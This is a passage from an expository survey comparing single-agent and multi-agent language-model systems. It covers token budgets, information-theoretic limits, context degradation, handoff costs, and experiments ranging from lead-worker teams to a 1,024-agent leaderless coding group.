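Tran and Kiela (2026), in *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning*, controlled the budget more directly by limiting *thinking tokens*, which a model uses to reason before it answers. A solo agent could use the whole budget in one go, while a team had to split it. The researchers gave four models questions that take several steps to answer, such as finding out who directed a film and then where that person was born.

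The experiments covered five kinds of team. In the one most like a solo agent, a planner broke the question into steps, agents worked on the steps one after another and passed on their results, and a final agent wrote the answer. In the other four, agents worked on subtasks in parallel, took different roles, debated, or answered separately before a judge picked the best answer.

With 500 thinking tokens, the solo agent was right 39.0 per cent of the time on average, debating agents 38.0 per cent, and agents working in sequence 37.6 per cent. With 100 tokens, debating agents were right 37.0 per cent of the time and the solo agent 29.0 per cent, but Tran and Kiela discount this result because 100 tokens are too few for any useful reasoning. At every larger budget, they found the solo agent either best or statistically indistinguishable from the best.

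The test for "indistinguishable" is lenient, since it requires only that the margins of error overlap. On one set of questions, with 500 tokens, Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 60.0 per cent alone and 66.0 per cent in a debate or a sequence. Under equal limits, solo agents used far fewer thinking tokens than the teams, and Gemini's visible reasoning often stopped well short of the limit. The comparison also leaves out the tokens that agents spend reading one another's messages, which would have raised the teams' totals. Anthropic credits much of its own agent team's advantage to extra computation, as a later section explains.

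Tran and Kiela have a theoretical reason to expect this result. Let Y be the right answer, C everything in a solo agent's context, and M a message that an agent writes on the basis of C. The *data processing inequality*, a basic theorem of information theory, states that

I(Y; C) ≥ I(Y; M)

where I is the mutual information, or how much one thing reveals about another. As in Pynadath and Tambe's proof, an agent with more information can still act as it would have with less, so an agent that has C can do at least as well as the receiver of M. The receiver may do worse, because M can leave something out. Suppose an agent works out that the answer is probably Ann but possibly Ben, and passes on only "Ann". If the next agent finds evidence against Ann, it has no way of getting back to Ben, while a solo agent would still have both names in its context.

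The argument assumes that the message contains nothing from outside C. In the financial tasks, a worker could open a company filing that the solo agent never got to, and the worker's message then contained new information. The solo agent could have opened the same filing, but it had limited turns and many other documents to read.

Sajjadi Mohammadabadi proves a version of the result for any number of agents and any exchange of messages. Let S be what all the agents see, and X₁ to Xₙ the evidence that only agents 1 to n have. If

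I(Y; X₁, …, Xₙ | S) = 0

then the agents' entire conversation reveals nothing about the answer to someone who already has S. When all the agents see the same input, they have no private evidence, so the condition always holds and their messages add no information.

The condition applies to all the private evidence taken together. Each agent's evidence may reveal nothing by itself, as with the cable's two connector types, so a developer who tested each agent's evidence separately would wrongly conclude that the agents had nothing to tell one another.

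The theorem describes an ideal reader that draws every possible conclusion from S. A real model can do better by thinking longer about what it already has, and a debate is one way to make it do so. The fair comparison is with other ways of spending the same tokens. If K agents debate for T rounds, and from the second round on each reads the others' latest messages, the debate costs as much as

KT + (T − 1) × K × (K − 1) × r

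separate answers, where r is the share of one answer's tokens that the model writes rather than reads. For five agents, two rounds and r = 0.5, that is 10 + 10 = 20 answers. When Sajjadi Mohammadabadi made this comparison on hard exam questions, debate scored 1.5 percentage points below a vote that used the same number of tokens.

Private evidence makes a gain possible but does not guarantee one. On hidden-profile tasks, like those in which the village leaders each knew something different, debate beat a pool of separate answers that used a smaller budget. But it did worse than guessing among the four options and a placebo in which the messages had unrelated content.

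### One long context or several short ones

The inequality also assumes that the solo agent makes full use of its context. Models fail to use some of the information in long or confusing texts, so in practice they work from something like a damaged copy of C. A good message can contain more usable information than the damaged copy, even though it cannot contain more information than C.

Tran and Kiela tested this by corrupting the text. According to The Decoder's *Stanford study reveals when teaming up AI agents is worth the compute*, teams outperformed single agents when the corruption was heavy, and weaker models gained more from working in teams. But the text in this test was corrupted from the start, whereas an agent's context usually gets harder to use as it fills up.

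*Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (Anchan and Sen, 2026) models this second kind of damage. In the model, a task consists of steps that must all succeed, and a step's chance of failure, ε, grows with the amount of text already in the context. Each step has a penalty of −ln(1 − ε), so penalties can be added across steps. If the total penalty is G, the task succeeds with probability e^(−G). A *handoff*, in which one agent passes its work to another in shortened form, adds a penalty h because it may lose information.

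Suppose a task has W separate branches of L steps each, and every step adds the same amount of text. If one agent does everything in a single context, it processes one unit of text at the first step, two at the second, and WL at the last. These add up to about ½(WL)² units, so the total text processed is proportional to (WL)². If each branch gets a fresh context, the total is proportional to W × L², plus an additional amount h for each branch.

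With four branches of ten steps, the comparison is 40² = 1,600 for one agent against 4 × 10² = 400 for a team. We can convert these into chances of success using Anchan and Sen's illustrative values, which are a base value of 0.007 per step, an additional 0.002 per unit of text, and h = 0.02. The table uses the exact sums and leaves out the work of combining the branches at the end.

| | One growing context | Four fresh contexts |
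|---|---|---|
| Basic cost of 40 steps | 0.28 | 0.28 |
| Cost of the growing context | 1.64 | 0.44 |
| Cost of four handoffs | 0 | 0.08 |
| Total | 1.92 | 0.80 |
| Chance that every step succeeds | 15% | 45% |

The fresh contexts would still be better unless each handoff had more than a 26 per cent chance of ruining the task (a penalty of 0.30).

None of this requires a second agent. A solo agent that finishes a branch, notes the result and clears its context before starting the next one uses exactly the same amount of compute. Four agents can work at the same time and finish sooner, but they are no more reliable than one agent that clears its context three times. If a team is compared with a solo agent that never clears its context, the team's advantage may therefore come from tidier contexts rather than from having more agents.

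The same trade-off applies to a single chain of steps. With the illustrative values, and a 300-token summary passed on after each 400-token step, one agent does better on chains of up to 21 steps and a series of fresh agents does better on longer ones. Handing over after every step is wasteful, though. On long tasks, the best number of steps per agent is roughly √(2h/a), where a is the penalty that each step's text adds. Here, that is between four and five steps. If failures did not become more likely as the context grew, handoffs would only reduce performance and one agent would do better at any length, in agreement with Tran and Kiela's theorem.

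Anchan and Sen tested the model by having gpt-oss-20b, a small open-weight language model, track the balance of a ledger. Some entries cancelled or released an earlier amount without repeating it, so the agent had to remember it. In the team, each agent handled five transactions, then wrote the next agent a note with the balance, the amounts on hold and the latest transactions.

A solo agent's failure rate per transaction rose from 2.7 per cent with fewer than 2,000 tokens in its context to 71 per cent with more than 36,000. Anchan and Sen used this curve and a separate measurement of the effect of handoffs to calculate how often each system should complete a ledger without a mistake. They left out percentage fees because one wrong balance makes every later fee wrong.

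| Transactions | Solo, predicted / actual | Team, predicted / actual | Final balance right, solo / team |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 46% / 50% | 61% / 69% | 49% / 64% |
| 50 | 1% / 6% | 27% / 24% | 4% / 18% |
| 100 | 0% / 0% | 7% / 11% | 0% / 10% |

The team did better than the solo agent at every length tested, and no prediction was off by more than nine percentage points. This is good evidence for the mechanism, at least with one small model on one task. However, the test was less demanding than a true forecast because Anchan and Sen settled the details of the calculation only after completing all the runs. They also did not test ledgers near the predicted crossing point of ten transactions, where a solo agent should do about as well as the team.

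Both systems had the same allowance for each transaction, but it didn't cover the notes. With 20 transactions, the team wrote twice as many tokens as the solo agent. With 100, the two wrote about the same amount, but the solo agent read two million tokens per ledger, ten times as many as the team, because it reread its growing context at every step.

PlanCraft and the ledgers both consist of steps in a fixed order, but teams lost heavily on PlanCraft and won on the ledgers, so the fixed order cannot be the only reason for the losses. A three-turn plan adds little to an agent's context, whereas 100 transactions add about 40,000 tokens. The ledger also suits a handoff unusually well because a short note can hold nearly everything the next agent needs.

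How soon a long context causes problems depends on what counts as a failure. In an earlier test, Anchan and Sen put up to 63,000 tokens of irrelevant text before arithmetic problems. The same model's rate of wrong answers hardly changed, from 5.5 to 6.0 per cent. But as the text grew longer, the model more often failed to follow an instruction at the top of the context to put the answer on a separate line. With the longest text, it left that line out in 25.5 per cent of cases. A developer might solve that by repeating the instruction next to the question, without adding agents.

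### How many messages a task needs

Besides any gain in reliability, a team can take in more text than fits in one context window, and it may finish sooner. Rizvi-Martel, Bhattamishra and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits and Limitations of Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning*, prove how much communication a team needs for three basic kinds of task. They divide an input of length N equally among w agents and count the total number of steps, the longest chain of steps that must run in sequence (which represents elapsed time), and the number of messages.

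| Task | Total steps | Elapsed time | Messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | w | constant | constant |
| State tracking | N | at most N/w + log w | w |
| k-hop reasoning | at most w × k | at most k | k |

The entries show how each quantity grows, ignoring constant factors. For entries without "at most", the researchers proved that no method can do better.

In a *recall* task, the agents look up one item. Suppose three agents each hold two entries of a phone book, and all know whose number they need. Each checks its entries, and the one that finds the name sends the number to a manager. With a thousand agents, one message would still be enough, so a team can search a huge text with almost no communication.

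In *state tracking*, the agents work out the combined effect of a long series of changes. For example, in the sequence 11100100, each 1 flips a switch and each 0 leaves it alone. Four agents get two digits each: 11, 10, 01 and 00. The first and fourth find no net effect, while the second and third find one flip each. The first agent then reports to the second, and the third reports to the fourth. The second and fourth now have one flip each. When the second reports its result to the fourth, the fourth finds that the two flips cancel, so the switch ends where it started.

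That took three messages. With 1,024 digits and 32 agents, the elapsed time falls from about 1,024 steps to about 32 + 5 = 37, but the agents have to send 31 messages. The total work does not fall, because together the agents still have to read every digit.

In *k-hop reasoning*, each answer determines the next question. To find the friend of Bea's boss, for example, one agent asks the others who Bea's boss is, and the agent that knows replies "Carl". The first agent then asks who Carl's friend is, and another agent replies. Each question and its answer make one hop, so this task takes two. A larger team could hold more facts but would not finish sooner, because no agent can look for Carl's friend before learning that Carl is the boss.

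On any such task, a solo agent can imitate a team by taking each member's turn in sequence, so a team never reduces the total number of steps by more than a constant factor. If the number of messages stays fixed however long the input gets, a solo agent with a large enough context window could also finish in a fixed number of steps. A team's time savings can therefore grow with the length of the input only if the number of messages grows too.

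The proofs assume a simplified language model that reads its context without mistakes, and they count every step equally, whether it draws on ten tokens or a million. They therefore leave out the errors that Anchan and Sen measured and the computation needed to reread a long context. For the k-hop questions in the Stanford study, the proofs suggest that splitting the work would have saved little time even if no handoff had lost information, because each agent would have had to wait for the one before it.

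## A lead agent that hands out work

Listing the board members of every information technology company in the S&P 500 takes dozens of lookups. None of them depends on another, so a team of agents can do the work with very few messages, as in the recall task above. Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system* (2025) reports that a team of agents found the correct answer, while a single agent that ran its searches one after another did not.

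Like the centralised teams that Kim and colleagues tested, this one has a lead agent and workers that report only to the lead. The system is a feature of Anthropic's chatbot Claude, and a question passes through it in six steps:

1. The lead agent plans how to approach the question and saves the plan outside its context window. The system cuts off any context longer than 200,000 tokens, which could otherwise delete the plan.
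2. The lead creates workers, typically three to five at once, and writes a task for each.
3. Each worker searches in a context window of its own. It runs several searches at a time, judges the results and searches again for whatever is missing.
4. Each worker returns condensed findings, such as a list of names. The web pages it read never enter the lead's context.
5. The lead combines the findings and creates more workers if something is still missing.
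6. A separate agent matches the claims in the finished report to passages in the sources and adds citations.

The lead has to tell each worker what to find out, what form the answer should take, which tools and sources to use, and where its task ends. Early versions of the lead wrote instructions as short as "research the semiconductor shortage". One worker investigated the car industry's 2021 chip crisis, while two others duplicated each other's research on 2025 supply chains. Early versions also sometimes created 50 workers for a simple question, so Anthropic added rules to the lead's instructions, such as using one worker for a simple fact and more than ten for complex research.

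In *AutoSwarm*, Li, Li and Huang (2026) use a program to enforce such instructions. Each subtask has one responsible agent, a defined output and conditions for accepting that output. A subtask that needs another's result cannot start until a reviewer accepts that result. They report that this design performed better than solo agents and other teams in programming, planning and financial analysis.

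In Anthropic's 2025 system, agents could not message each other while the workers were searching. The lead agent waited for the whole group to finish, so it could not redirect a worker that had gone wrong, and one slow worker could hold up the rest of the system.

### What the extra tokens bought

A team of agents outperformed a solo agent by 90.2 per cent on Anthropic's internal test of research questions. The solo agent and the team's lead ran on Claude Opus 4, and the workers ran on a smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4. The gain is relative, and Anthropic gives no underlying scores, so it could mean a rise from 10 to 19 per cent or from 50 to 95.

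The team also used far more tokens. Anthropic found that agents use about four times as many tokens as an ordinary chat and teams about 15 times as many, so a team uses nearly four times as many as a solo agent. Token use alone explained 80 per cent of the variation in performance on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure information on the web. Adding the number of tool calls and the choice of model raised this to 95 per cent. Anthropic concludes that teams work mainly because they help to use enough tokens on the problem.

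All these figures are Anthropic's own, and the 80 per cent and 90.2 per cent come from different tests. The link between tokens and performance is only a correlation. Anthropic did not report how a solo agent performed with four times as many tokens. It might have done as well as the team, or it might have filled its context window with web pages and done worse.

A team does not necessarily save time either. Anthropic cut research time on complex questions by up to 90 per cent by running searches in parallel, but only compared with its own earlier agents, which searched in sequence. Anthropic's *When to use multi-agent systems (and when not to)*, from January 2026, warns that teams often take longer than a solo agent because they do so much more computation. It puts their token use at three to ten times that of a solo agent on equivalent tasks. Some developers spent months building a team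 and then found that better instructions for a single agent worked equally well.

### Decisions that nobody writes down

The day before Anthropic described its research system, Walden Yan of Cognition, the company behind the coding agent Devin, advised developers not to build such teams. *Don't Build Multi-Agents* (Yan, 2025) gives the example of copying Flappy Bird, a game in which the player taps to steer a bird through gaps between green pipes. A lead agent asks one worker for a moving background with pipes and another for a bird that can move up and down. The first worker builds a background that looks like Super Mario Bros., and the second builds a bird that moves nothing like the one in the game. The lead then has to combine two mismatched parts.

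Yan recommends giving each agent the full record of what earlier agents did, rather than a message about it. He argues that showing both workers the user's original request may not be enough, because in a real product the request is usually spread over a long conversation, and the lead may have read files and run commands before it divided the task. Any of those details could change what a subtask means.

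Even if both workers start from the same complete record, they may still draw the bird and the background in different styles, because they work at the same time and neither sees what the other is doing. As Yan puts it, "Actions carry implicit decisions". For example, a programmer who writes a few lines of code makes many decisions that nobody asked about.

Suppose one worker in the example makes the gaps between the pipes 100 pixels high, and the other makes each tap lift the bird by 120 pixels. Both parts work by themselves, but in the finished game the bird cannot flap inside a gap without hitting a pipe. A message of a few tokens would prevent this, but each worker chooses hundreds of such numbers, and neither knows which matter to the other. The agents in CooperBench had the same difficulty when they exchanged 3,000 words about their code and overlooked a contradictory default value.

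The lead could try to settle every shared decision in advance, but then it would have to do much of the design work itself. If the agents instead shared everything, five workers with records of 50,000 tokens each would produce 250,000 tokens in total, more than the lead's context window in Anthropic's system can hold. The workers would also lose the short, clean contexts that gave teams their advantage in the ledger experiment.

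Yan prefers a single agent that works through the whole task in sequence. When its history gets too long, another model compresses it into the key events and decisions. This compression is also a kind of handoff and can lose the same details, and Yan admits it is hard to get right. But the agent still has a record of its earlier decisions when it makes each new one.

Yan's Flappy Bird example is a thought experiment, and he gives no measurements. His best practical evidence comes from 2024 coding tools in which a large model described a change and a small model rewrote the file. The small model often misread the description when it was slightly ambiguous. By 2025, a single model usually decided on the change and made it.

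### Reading and writing

The two companies disagreed less than the title of Yan's post suggests. Anthropic had also written that most coding has fewer independent subtasks than research, and that agents were not yet good at coordinating in real time. Yan approved of how Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, used its workers. As of June 2025, those workers usually answered questions rather than writing code, and they never worked in parallel with the main agent.

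The companies agree that it is safer to split up reading than writing. If two workers research the same company and disagree about who chairs its board, the lead can compare their reports before relying on either. But when workers write code based on conflicting assumptions, someone has to find those assumptions in the program and rewrite the code.

Yan revised his advice ten months later in *Multi-Agents* (2026). He now supports teams in which one agent makes all the changes and the others contribute information or judgement. Anthropic's *Multi-agent coordination patterns* (2026) describes a similar arrangement in Claude Code, where the main agent writes the code while workers search in the background. It also warns that workers editing the same code in parallel can make incompatible changes.

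One of Cognition's additional agents reviews the code that Devin writes. According to Yan, it finds an average of two bugs per proposed change, about 58 per cent of them severe. It works best when it has seen none of Devin's earlier work, which seems to contradict his advice to share as much context as possible. He says that a reviewer with a short context notices more and can flag a bad instruction that Devin followed. The reviewer can also recover much of what it needs by reading the code. Devin still has the user's request, so it decides which of the reviewer's objections to act on. Yan does not say how often the reviewer raises false alarms.

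In another experiment, a small, cheap model did the work and consulted a stronger one when it got stuck. This did not work well because the small model often failed to recognise when it needed help or what to ask. It did better when it sent its full context with a broad question such as "what should I do?", so that the stronger model could pick out what mattered. Cognition had more success when both models were strong, as with Claude and GPT.

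Devin can now manage other Devins on projects too large for one agent, such as a feature that takes ten separate code changes. These workers presumably write code, so the arrangement stretches Yan's own rule. He reports that managers gave overly detailed instructions despite having little context on the code, and acted as if workers had the same information they did. Workers also didn't pass on discoveries that affected other workers until Cognition made a special effort to get them to.

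Reading tasks can also have this last problem. Anthropic gives the example of several workers reviewing the same program. If the worker checking security finds a flaw in how users log in, that may change the conclusions of another worker assessing the design. Only the lead can pass the finding on, and it first has to recognise that the finding matters. Reading tasks are safer only to the extent that their subtasks depend less on each other, which is usually but not always the case.

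### Rebuilding programs from the outside

In *Scaling Inference-Time Compute with Teams of Coding Agents* (2026), Samway, D'souza and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Cohere, tested what coding agents should hand out, using the 200 tasks of ProgramBench. In each task, the agents get a finished program and its documentation, and have to write a new program that behaves the same way. They can run the original but may not look at its source code or take it apart. Hidden tests then compare the two programs' behaviour. The scores below are out of 100.

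The lead agent gets the full task, writes subtasks and decides how many workers to create, up to a limit of five. Each worker starts with an empty context and sees only its own subtask, not the full task or the other workers' conversations. All the agents share one file system. When a worker finishes, its last message goes to the lead, which can later give the worker more work. Agents cannot exchange messages while a worker is running, except in one experiment described below.

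The researchers compared teams whose lead delegated planning (running the program and working out how it behaves), writing code, checking the result, or all three. The lead did the rest itself. Most of the agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, a strong model, or on GPT-5.6 Luna, whose tokens cost 5 to 6 per cent as much. This table shows teams with a Sol lead that could keep working while its workers ran.

| What the lead delegated | Score, Sol workers | Cost per task | Score, Luna workers | Cost per task |
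|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (solo Sol agent) | 57.7 | $0.38 | – | – |
| Planning | 63.6 | $1.24 | 60.5 | $0.50 |
| Writing code | 59.3 | $0.84 | 56.3 | $0.45 |
| Checking | 59.1 | $1.15 | 58.1 | $0.48 |
| All three | 63.2 | $2.55 | 58.1 | $0.72 |

An all-Sol team that delegated everything beat the solo agent by 5.5 points but cost almost seven times as much. Delegating only planning produced the same improvement at half the cost. Across the settings Samway and colleagues tried with Sol, teams cost roughly three to seven times as much as solo agents and took longer. When the lead delegated everything and waited for its workers, it handed out 794 subtasks per benchmark run before any agent wrote code and another 830 afterward. Those later subtasks did not raise the score.

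These results do not show that a team is the best way to spend the extra money, because Samway and colleagues did not give the solo agent a larger budget, more attempts or a higher reasoning-effort setting. The solo scores in the table also depend on detailed instructions to plan, write and check in turn. Without them, the solo agent scored 52.1 at a cost of 24 cents. The instructions therefore added about as many points as a full team did, for an extra 14 cents.

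The benefit also varied between models. On the full set of tasks, Claude Opus 4.7 rarely delegated when its instructions left the choice open, so its team scored the same as a solo agent. Claude Haiku 4.5 delegated readily, but its teams cost about twice as much as the solo agent and scored no better or slightly worse.

A lead that can keep working while its workers run must still wait for their results when it needs them. With minimal instructions, Sol teams scored 61.8 when the lead had to wait for its workers and 55.9 when it did not. In the runs that Samway and colleagues inspected, the lead often acted on partial results or ended the task before its workers had finished. Instructing the lead to collect every report before proceeding closed the gap in scores.

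### Cheap planners and cheap programmers

Planning is the closest of these stages to reading. A worker tries the original program with different inputs and reports what happens, and the lead makes the decisions about the new code. This made it possible to save money by using a cheaper model for the planners. A Sol lead with Luna planners scored 2.8 points higher than the solo agent and cost 12 cents more per task. With Sol planners, the gain was 5.9 points and the added cost was 86 cents, so the Luna planners provided nearly half the gain for about 14 per cent of the added cost.

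When Luna workers wrote code instead, the team scored 1.4 points less than the solo agent and cost more. The lead can check a claim in a weak planner's report against the original program, but it has to find a weak programmer's mistakes after they are already in the code. Cheap workers also could not make up for a weak lead. A team with the mid-priced model GPT-5.6 Terra as lead and Luna planners scored 51.6, about six points below a solo Sol agent, though at roughly half the cost.

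Samway and colleagues then fixed the number of Luna workers at two, four, eight or 16 and ran each size once. With planners, the score kept rising, by 2.2 points between two and 16 workers. With workers that wrote or checked code, it rose up to four workers and then levelled off, apart from a slight fall that chance could explain.

Each planner ran the original program about seven times regardless of team size, so larger teams gathered more information. Two planners ran it 15 times in total and sent the lead 17,000 characters of reports, while sixteen planners ran it 109 times and sent 75,000 characters. At about four characters per token, the sixteen planners' reports came to around 19,000 tokens, which a modern model can easily read.

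Adding programmers brought no such benefit because they hardly ever ran the original program. They divided the same plan into more files, and each programmer's assignment shrank from 1,400 characters to 400. The lead ran the original program only five or six times in its final check, whether it had two modules to combine or 16. Workers almost never edited the same file, so merge conflicts do not explain why the score stopped rising.

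This pattern fits Yan's argument, but the score may have levelled off because a weaker model wrote more of the code, even if the parts fitted together well. As the team grew from two to 16 programmers, the share of edits made by the weaker model, Luna, rose from 54 to 85 per cent. A test with up to 16 Sol programmers would help to separate the two effects.

The all-Sol teams provide some evidence against Yan's original advice, because delegating code to parallel Sol workers raised the score slightly, from 57.7 to 59.3. But the lead had instructions to settle the shared interfaces first, give each worker its own files and write the connecting code itself. It also created only about two programmers per task, and they produced about a fifth of the team's tokens. The experiment shows that some parallel writing can work when one agent has already made the shared decisions.

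The 17-agent team, a Sol lead with 16 Luna planners, scored within 1.4 points of an all-Sol team and cost 70 per cent less. Judging by the scores, that all-Sol team was the one that delegated everything. Compared with the all-Sol team that delegated only planning, the saving would be closer to 40 per cent.

Delegating planning lost its advantage on another benchmark, Commit0-Lite, where agents rebuild 16 Python libraries starting with existing files, an empty outline of each function and all the tests. Delegating coding was the best single choice in eight of ten settings, and delegating planning was never clearly best. The outlines settle many of the decisions on which parallel programmers might clash, and little remains to discover. This supports the idea that coupling matters more than whether a worker reads or writes. The evidence is thin, though, because each setting had only one run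 and Sol already scored perfectly on 12 of the 16 tasks.

### Messages during the work

In the experiments so far, a worker that discovered something partway through its task could not tell other agents until it had finished. Samway and colleagues therefore gave every agent a tool for messaging any other running agent, and another for checking which agents were running. They compared each team's score with and without the message tool. The table shows teams that delegated all three kinds of work.

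| Team (lead and workers) | Messages per task | Workers' questions answered | Workers' messages that failed | Change in score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sol and Sol | 16.9 | 74% | 1% | +0.4 ± 1.2 |
| Sol and Luna | 13.8 | 16% | 55% | −1.3 ± 1.2 |
| Terra and Terra | 13.3 | 28% | 0% | −1.4 ± 1.5 |
| Terra and Luna | 14.3 | 20% | 50% | −3.5 ± 1.5 |
| Luna and Luna | 10.9 | 9% | 50% | −7.1 ± 2.3 |

No team clearly did better with messages, and every team with Luna workers did worse. With minimal instructions, all-Luna teams also lost 4.4 points, while the changes for Sol and Terra were within the margin of error.

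Stronger models wrote more. With minimal instructions, teams on all three models sent seven to nine messages per task, but the Sol team's messages totaled 13,700 characters and the Luna team's totaled 4,000. With the detailed instructions, the lead of an all-Sol team sent its workers two messages per task, while the lead of an all-Luna team sent about one every five or six tasks.

Most messages went to the lead, including 84 per cent of those in the all-Sol team. They contained interim findings, proposed interfaces, failed checks and questions. With minimal instructions, Sol workers typically sent them 82 per cent of the way through their work, shortly before the lead would have received their final report. With detailed instructions, the typical message came earlier, at 61 per cent, but the score did not improve.

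The most common question was where to find the original program, because a worker's own build had overwritten the copy in the shared workspace. Sol's lead usually replied within seconds with the location of another copy. This was useful, but a line in the original assignment could have prevented the question.

About half of the Luna workers' messages failed because they named the recipient incorrectly or addressed an agent that did not exist. This probably wasted effort, but it cannot fully explain the losses. Luna workers with a Sol lead had the highest failure rate but lost only 1.3 points, so the model that received the messages and directed the work seems to have mattered too. The additional text may have distracted Luna, as raw context distracted Qwen3.5-9B, but Samway and colleagues did not test this.

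Workers rarely wrote to each other. Sol workers exchanged 0.7 messages per task, and only 1.0 when instructed to treat the other agents as collaborators. Samway and colleagues suggest that agents may need training to coordinate, which a later section covers. They also point out that the lead could keep track of the whole task, so workers had little need to inform one another directly.

The instructions to divide the work into separate parts probably reduced that need further. If one worker had written the pipes and another the bird, they would have had more to discuss. But CooperBench gave agents coupled features, and messages did not help them finish more tasks either. A lack of things to discuss is therefore unlikely to be the only reason.

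## A thousand agents without a leader

A lead agent has to write every assignment and read every report, so its context window limits how many workers it can manage. In the ProgramBench experiments by Samway and colleagues, 16 planners sent their lead about 19,000 tokens of reports. With reports of the same length, 1,024 planners would send about 1.2 million tokens, over four times the context window of each agent in the next experiment.

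In *Agensh*, Zhan, Song and colleagues (2026) at Microsoft Research ran up to 1,024 GPT-5.6 Sol agents on a single programming task without a lead agent. Every agent got the same instructions, apart from an ID number, and had to find its own work.

### One loop and three channels

The tasks again come from ProgramBench, where agents rebuild a program without seeing its source code. Each agent repeats the same loop until time runs out:

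1. *Gather context.* It reads the goal, the current code and what others have found. It also runs the original program to look for behaviour that nobody has rebuilt yet.
2. *Claim a subtask.* It posts a short note naming the part it is about to build.
3. *Act.* It writes the code in a private copy of the project.
4. *Verify.* It runs the original and its own version on the same inputs and corrects the code until the results match.
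5. *Merge.* It adds its work to the common version, posts a summary of the change and starts again.

No agent has to wait for the others to finish a step. They share information through three channels:

- *A shared code repository.* This is a *shared workspace*, a set of files that all the agents can read and change. The agents manage it with Git, a program that keeps a history of every change. If there is a merge conflict, Git blocks the later merge, and that agent has to update its copy, test it again and retry.
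- *Messages with two priorities.* An agent can post to a channel that everyone reads or write directly to one other agent. Channel posts wait until the reader begins its next turn. A direct message arrives during the current turn, along with the result of the recipient's next call to one of the system's tools.
- *A searchable record of short entries.* Each entry has a type. OBSERVED is for something an agent has noticed about the original program, FACT for something it has confirmed, and FAIL for an idea that turned out to be wrong. CLAIM marks work in progress, and PATCH_SUMMARY describes a finished change. New entries reach the other agents during their current turn, and an agent can search the whole record by keyword.

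The instructions rank FAIL entries as the most valuable because they keep other agents from wasting time on the same dead end.

An entry can have at most 100 characters, or 300 if it summarises a change. Its author can attach details, which others open only if they need them. The cap matters because every entry goes to every agent. A hundred characters are about 25 tokens, so if each of the 1,024 agents posts one entry, each agent receives about 25,600 tokens and the group receives about 26 million in total.

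If each of the thousand agents wrote an entry of 1,000 tokens, an agent reading them all would have to take in a million tokens, nearly four times the model's limit of 272,000. If every agent sent just one message to all the others, the bound that Liu, Kong and Pei give would limit each message to 265 tokens, even if the agents read nothing else.

### Two agents claim the same work

In one run, two agents claimed overlapping parts of FFmpeg, a program that converts video and audio. They discussed the overlap, and one of them changed its plan and took on work that complemented the other's. Zhan and colleagues do not print the messages, but the system's rules show how such an exchange would go. Suppose the overlap concerned subtitles:

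1. Agent 12 posts a CLAIM for converting subtitles and starts writing code.
2. Agent 40 has chosen the same job at almost the same moment and posts its own CLAIM.
3. Agent 12 makes its next tool call and receives agent 40's claim along with the result. It could ignore a claim on another part of the program, but its instructions are to settle an overlap by direct message.
4. Agent 12 writes to agent 40, which gets the message during its current turn, before it has written much code.
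5. They agree that agent 40 will build something related, such as the display of subtitles on the video. Agent 40 posts a new CLAIM, and both carry on.

Nothing enforces a claim, so two agents that don't notice their work overlaps may build the same feature twice. Git blocks the second merge only if they have edited the same lines. To reduce collisions, the researchers launched one agent every 30 seconds during the first hour and one every three seconds after that, so most agents started with a list of existing claims to read.

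An agent in Agensh can read all the code the others have merged and test the combined program, whereas the paired agents in CooperBench never saw each other's code.

### Same deadline, far more computation

Zhan and colleagues chose the five ProgramBench tasks on which leading models had done worst. Besides FFmpeg, these were the document converter pandoc, the molecular simulator gromacs, the programming language PHP and the code indexer ctags. Every group had six hours and no internet access. The score is the share of hidden tests that the rebuilt program passes.

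| Agents | Mean of five programs | Pandoc alone |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19.31% | 33.89% |
| 8 | 20.68% | – |
| 32 | 26.52% | – |
| 128 | 28.78% | 50.94% |
| 1,024 | – | 55.06% |

Eight agents did little better than one, and the largest gain came between eight and 32. That jump may not be a real threshold, because the paper does not report repeated runs, and an unusually good or bad result on one program could shift the mean by a point or two. Pandoc also gained more points than the other programs. The mean for the other four rises from 15.7 per cent with one agent to 23.2 per cent with 128.

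Larger groups also made progress sooner. On pandoc, a group of 128 agents had passed 30 per cent of the tests by the 30-minute check. A group of 32 reached that level by 60 minutes and a group of eight by 90, while the single agent was still below it after two hours. Because of the staggered launch, only about 60 of the 128 agents had started by the 30-minute check.

All the groups had the same amount of time, but the larger ones used far more computation. Based on the launch schedule, the 1,024 agents ran for a total of about 4,840 hours, compared with 700 hours for the 128 agents and six for the single agent. The last 4.1 points on pandoc therefore took over 4,000 additional agent-hours. Agent-hours are only a rough measure of computation, since an agent may spend part of its time waiting, and Zhan and colleagues do not report token counts.

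The results are therefore more useful to someone with a deadline than to someone with a fixed budget. They do not show how far a single agent would get in 700 hours. It might not use the time well, because solo agents tend to stop early, and the researchers had to prompt even the six-hour solo agent to keep looking for work.

Zhan and colleagues also argue that a lead agent would limit the size of the group, but they did not test a group of 128 with a lead. They also did not test a group that shared only the repository, which would have shown how much the messages and the record contributed.

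### Roles that nobody assigned

No agent was in charge, but the researchers wrote the loop into every agent's instructions, and 45 minutes before the end they told all the agents to stop starting new features and merge what they had. The agents decided who built, reviewed and merged each part.

When eight agents worked on gromacs, several agreed on how their modules would connect and then wrote them separately. When 32 agents worked on PHP, several had approved a change before another found a case in which it failed, and they withdrew their approval until the author had fixed the problem. In groups of 128, agents began to choose reviewers with relevant experience and to go back to the same ones.

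Two agents in the group of 128 working on pandoc also worked out a procedure for merging. The author of a change would update and test it, then send its identifier to another agent, which would check the change and merge it. Other agents adopted the procedure and, after some failures, revised it so that the second agent did every step from updating to merging.

With 1,024 agents, several specialised in merging other agents' work. An agent with finished code would message a few of these integrators, hand the code to the first that gave a valid reply and cancel its other requests. Merging had probably become a bottleneck at that scale. While one agent tests its changes against the common version, hundreds of others may be altering that version, so the agent may have to update and test again.

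These are selected episodes, and Zhan and colleagues do not count how often each kind of behaviour occurred. The episodes come from different programs as well as groups of different sizes, so we cannot tell whether a behaviour needed a larger group. We also do not know whether the roles raised the scores.

Agents that organise themselves can also waste a lot of time. Tom's Hardware's *AI agent swarms unleashed in Minecraft to ‘build a thriving civilization’* describes a three-hour trial with 50 agents, apparently all running on GPT-6.1 Sol. After zombies attacked on the first night, the agents dropped many of their early plans and became cautious. Four of them spent 11 minutes appointing a "sole fertilizer operator" for one piece of bone meal and one block of wheat. The trial's organisers said they had noticed similar behaviour in coding agents.

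### Whether larger groups achieve more or only finish sooner

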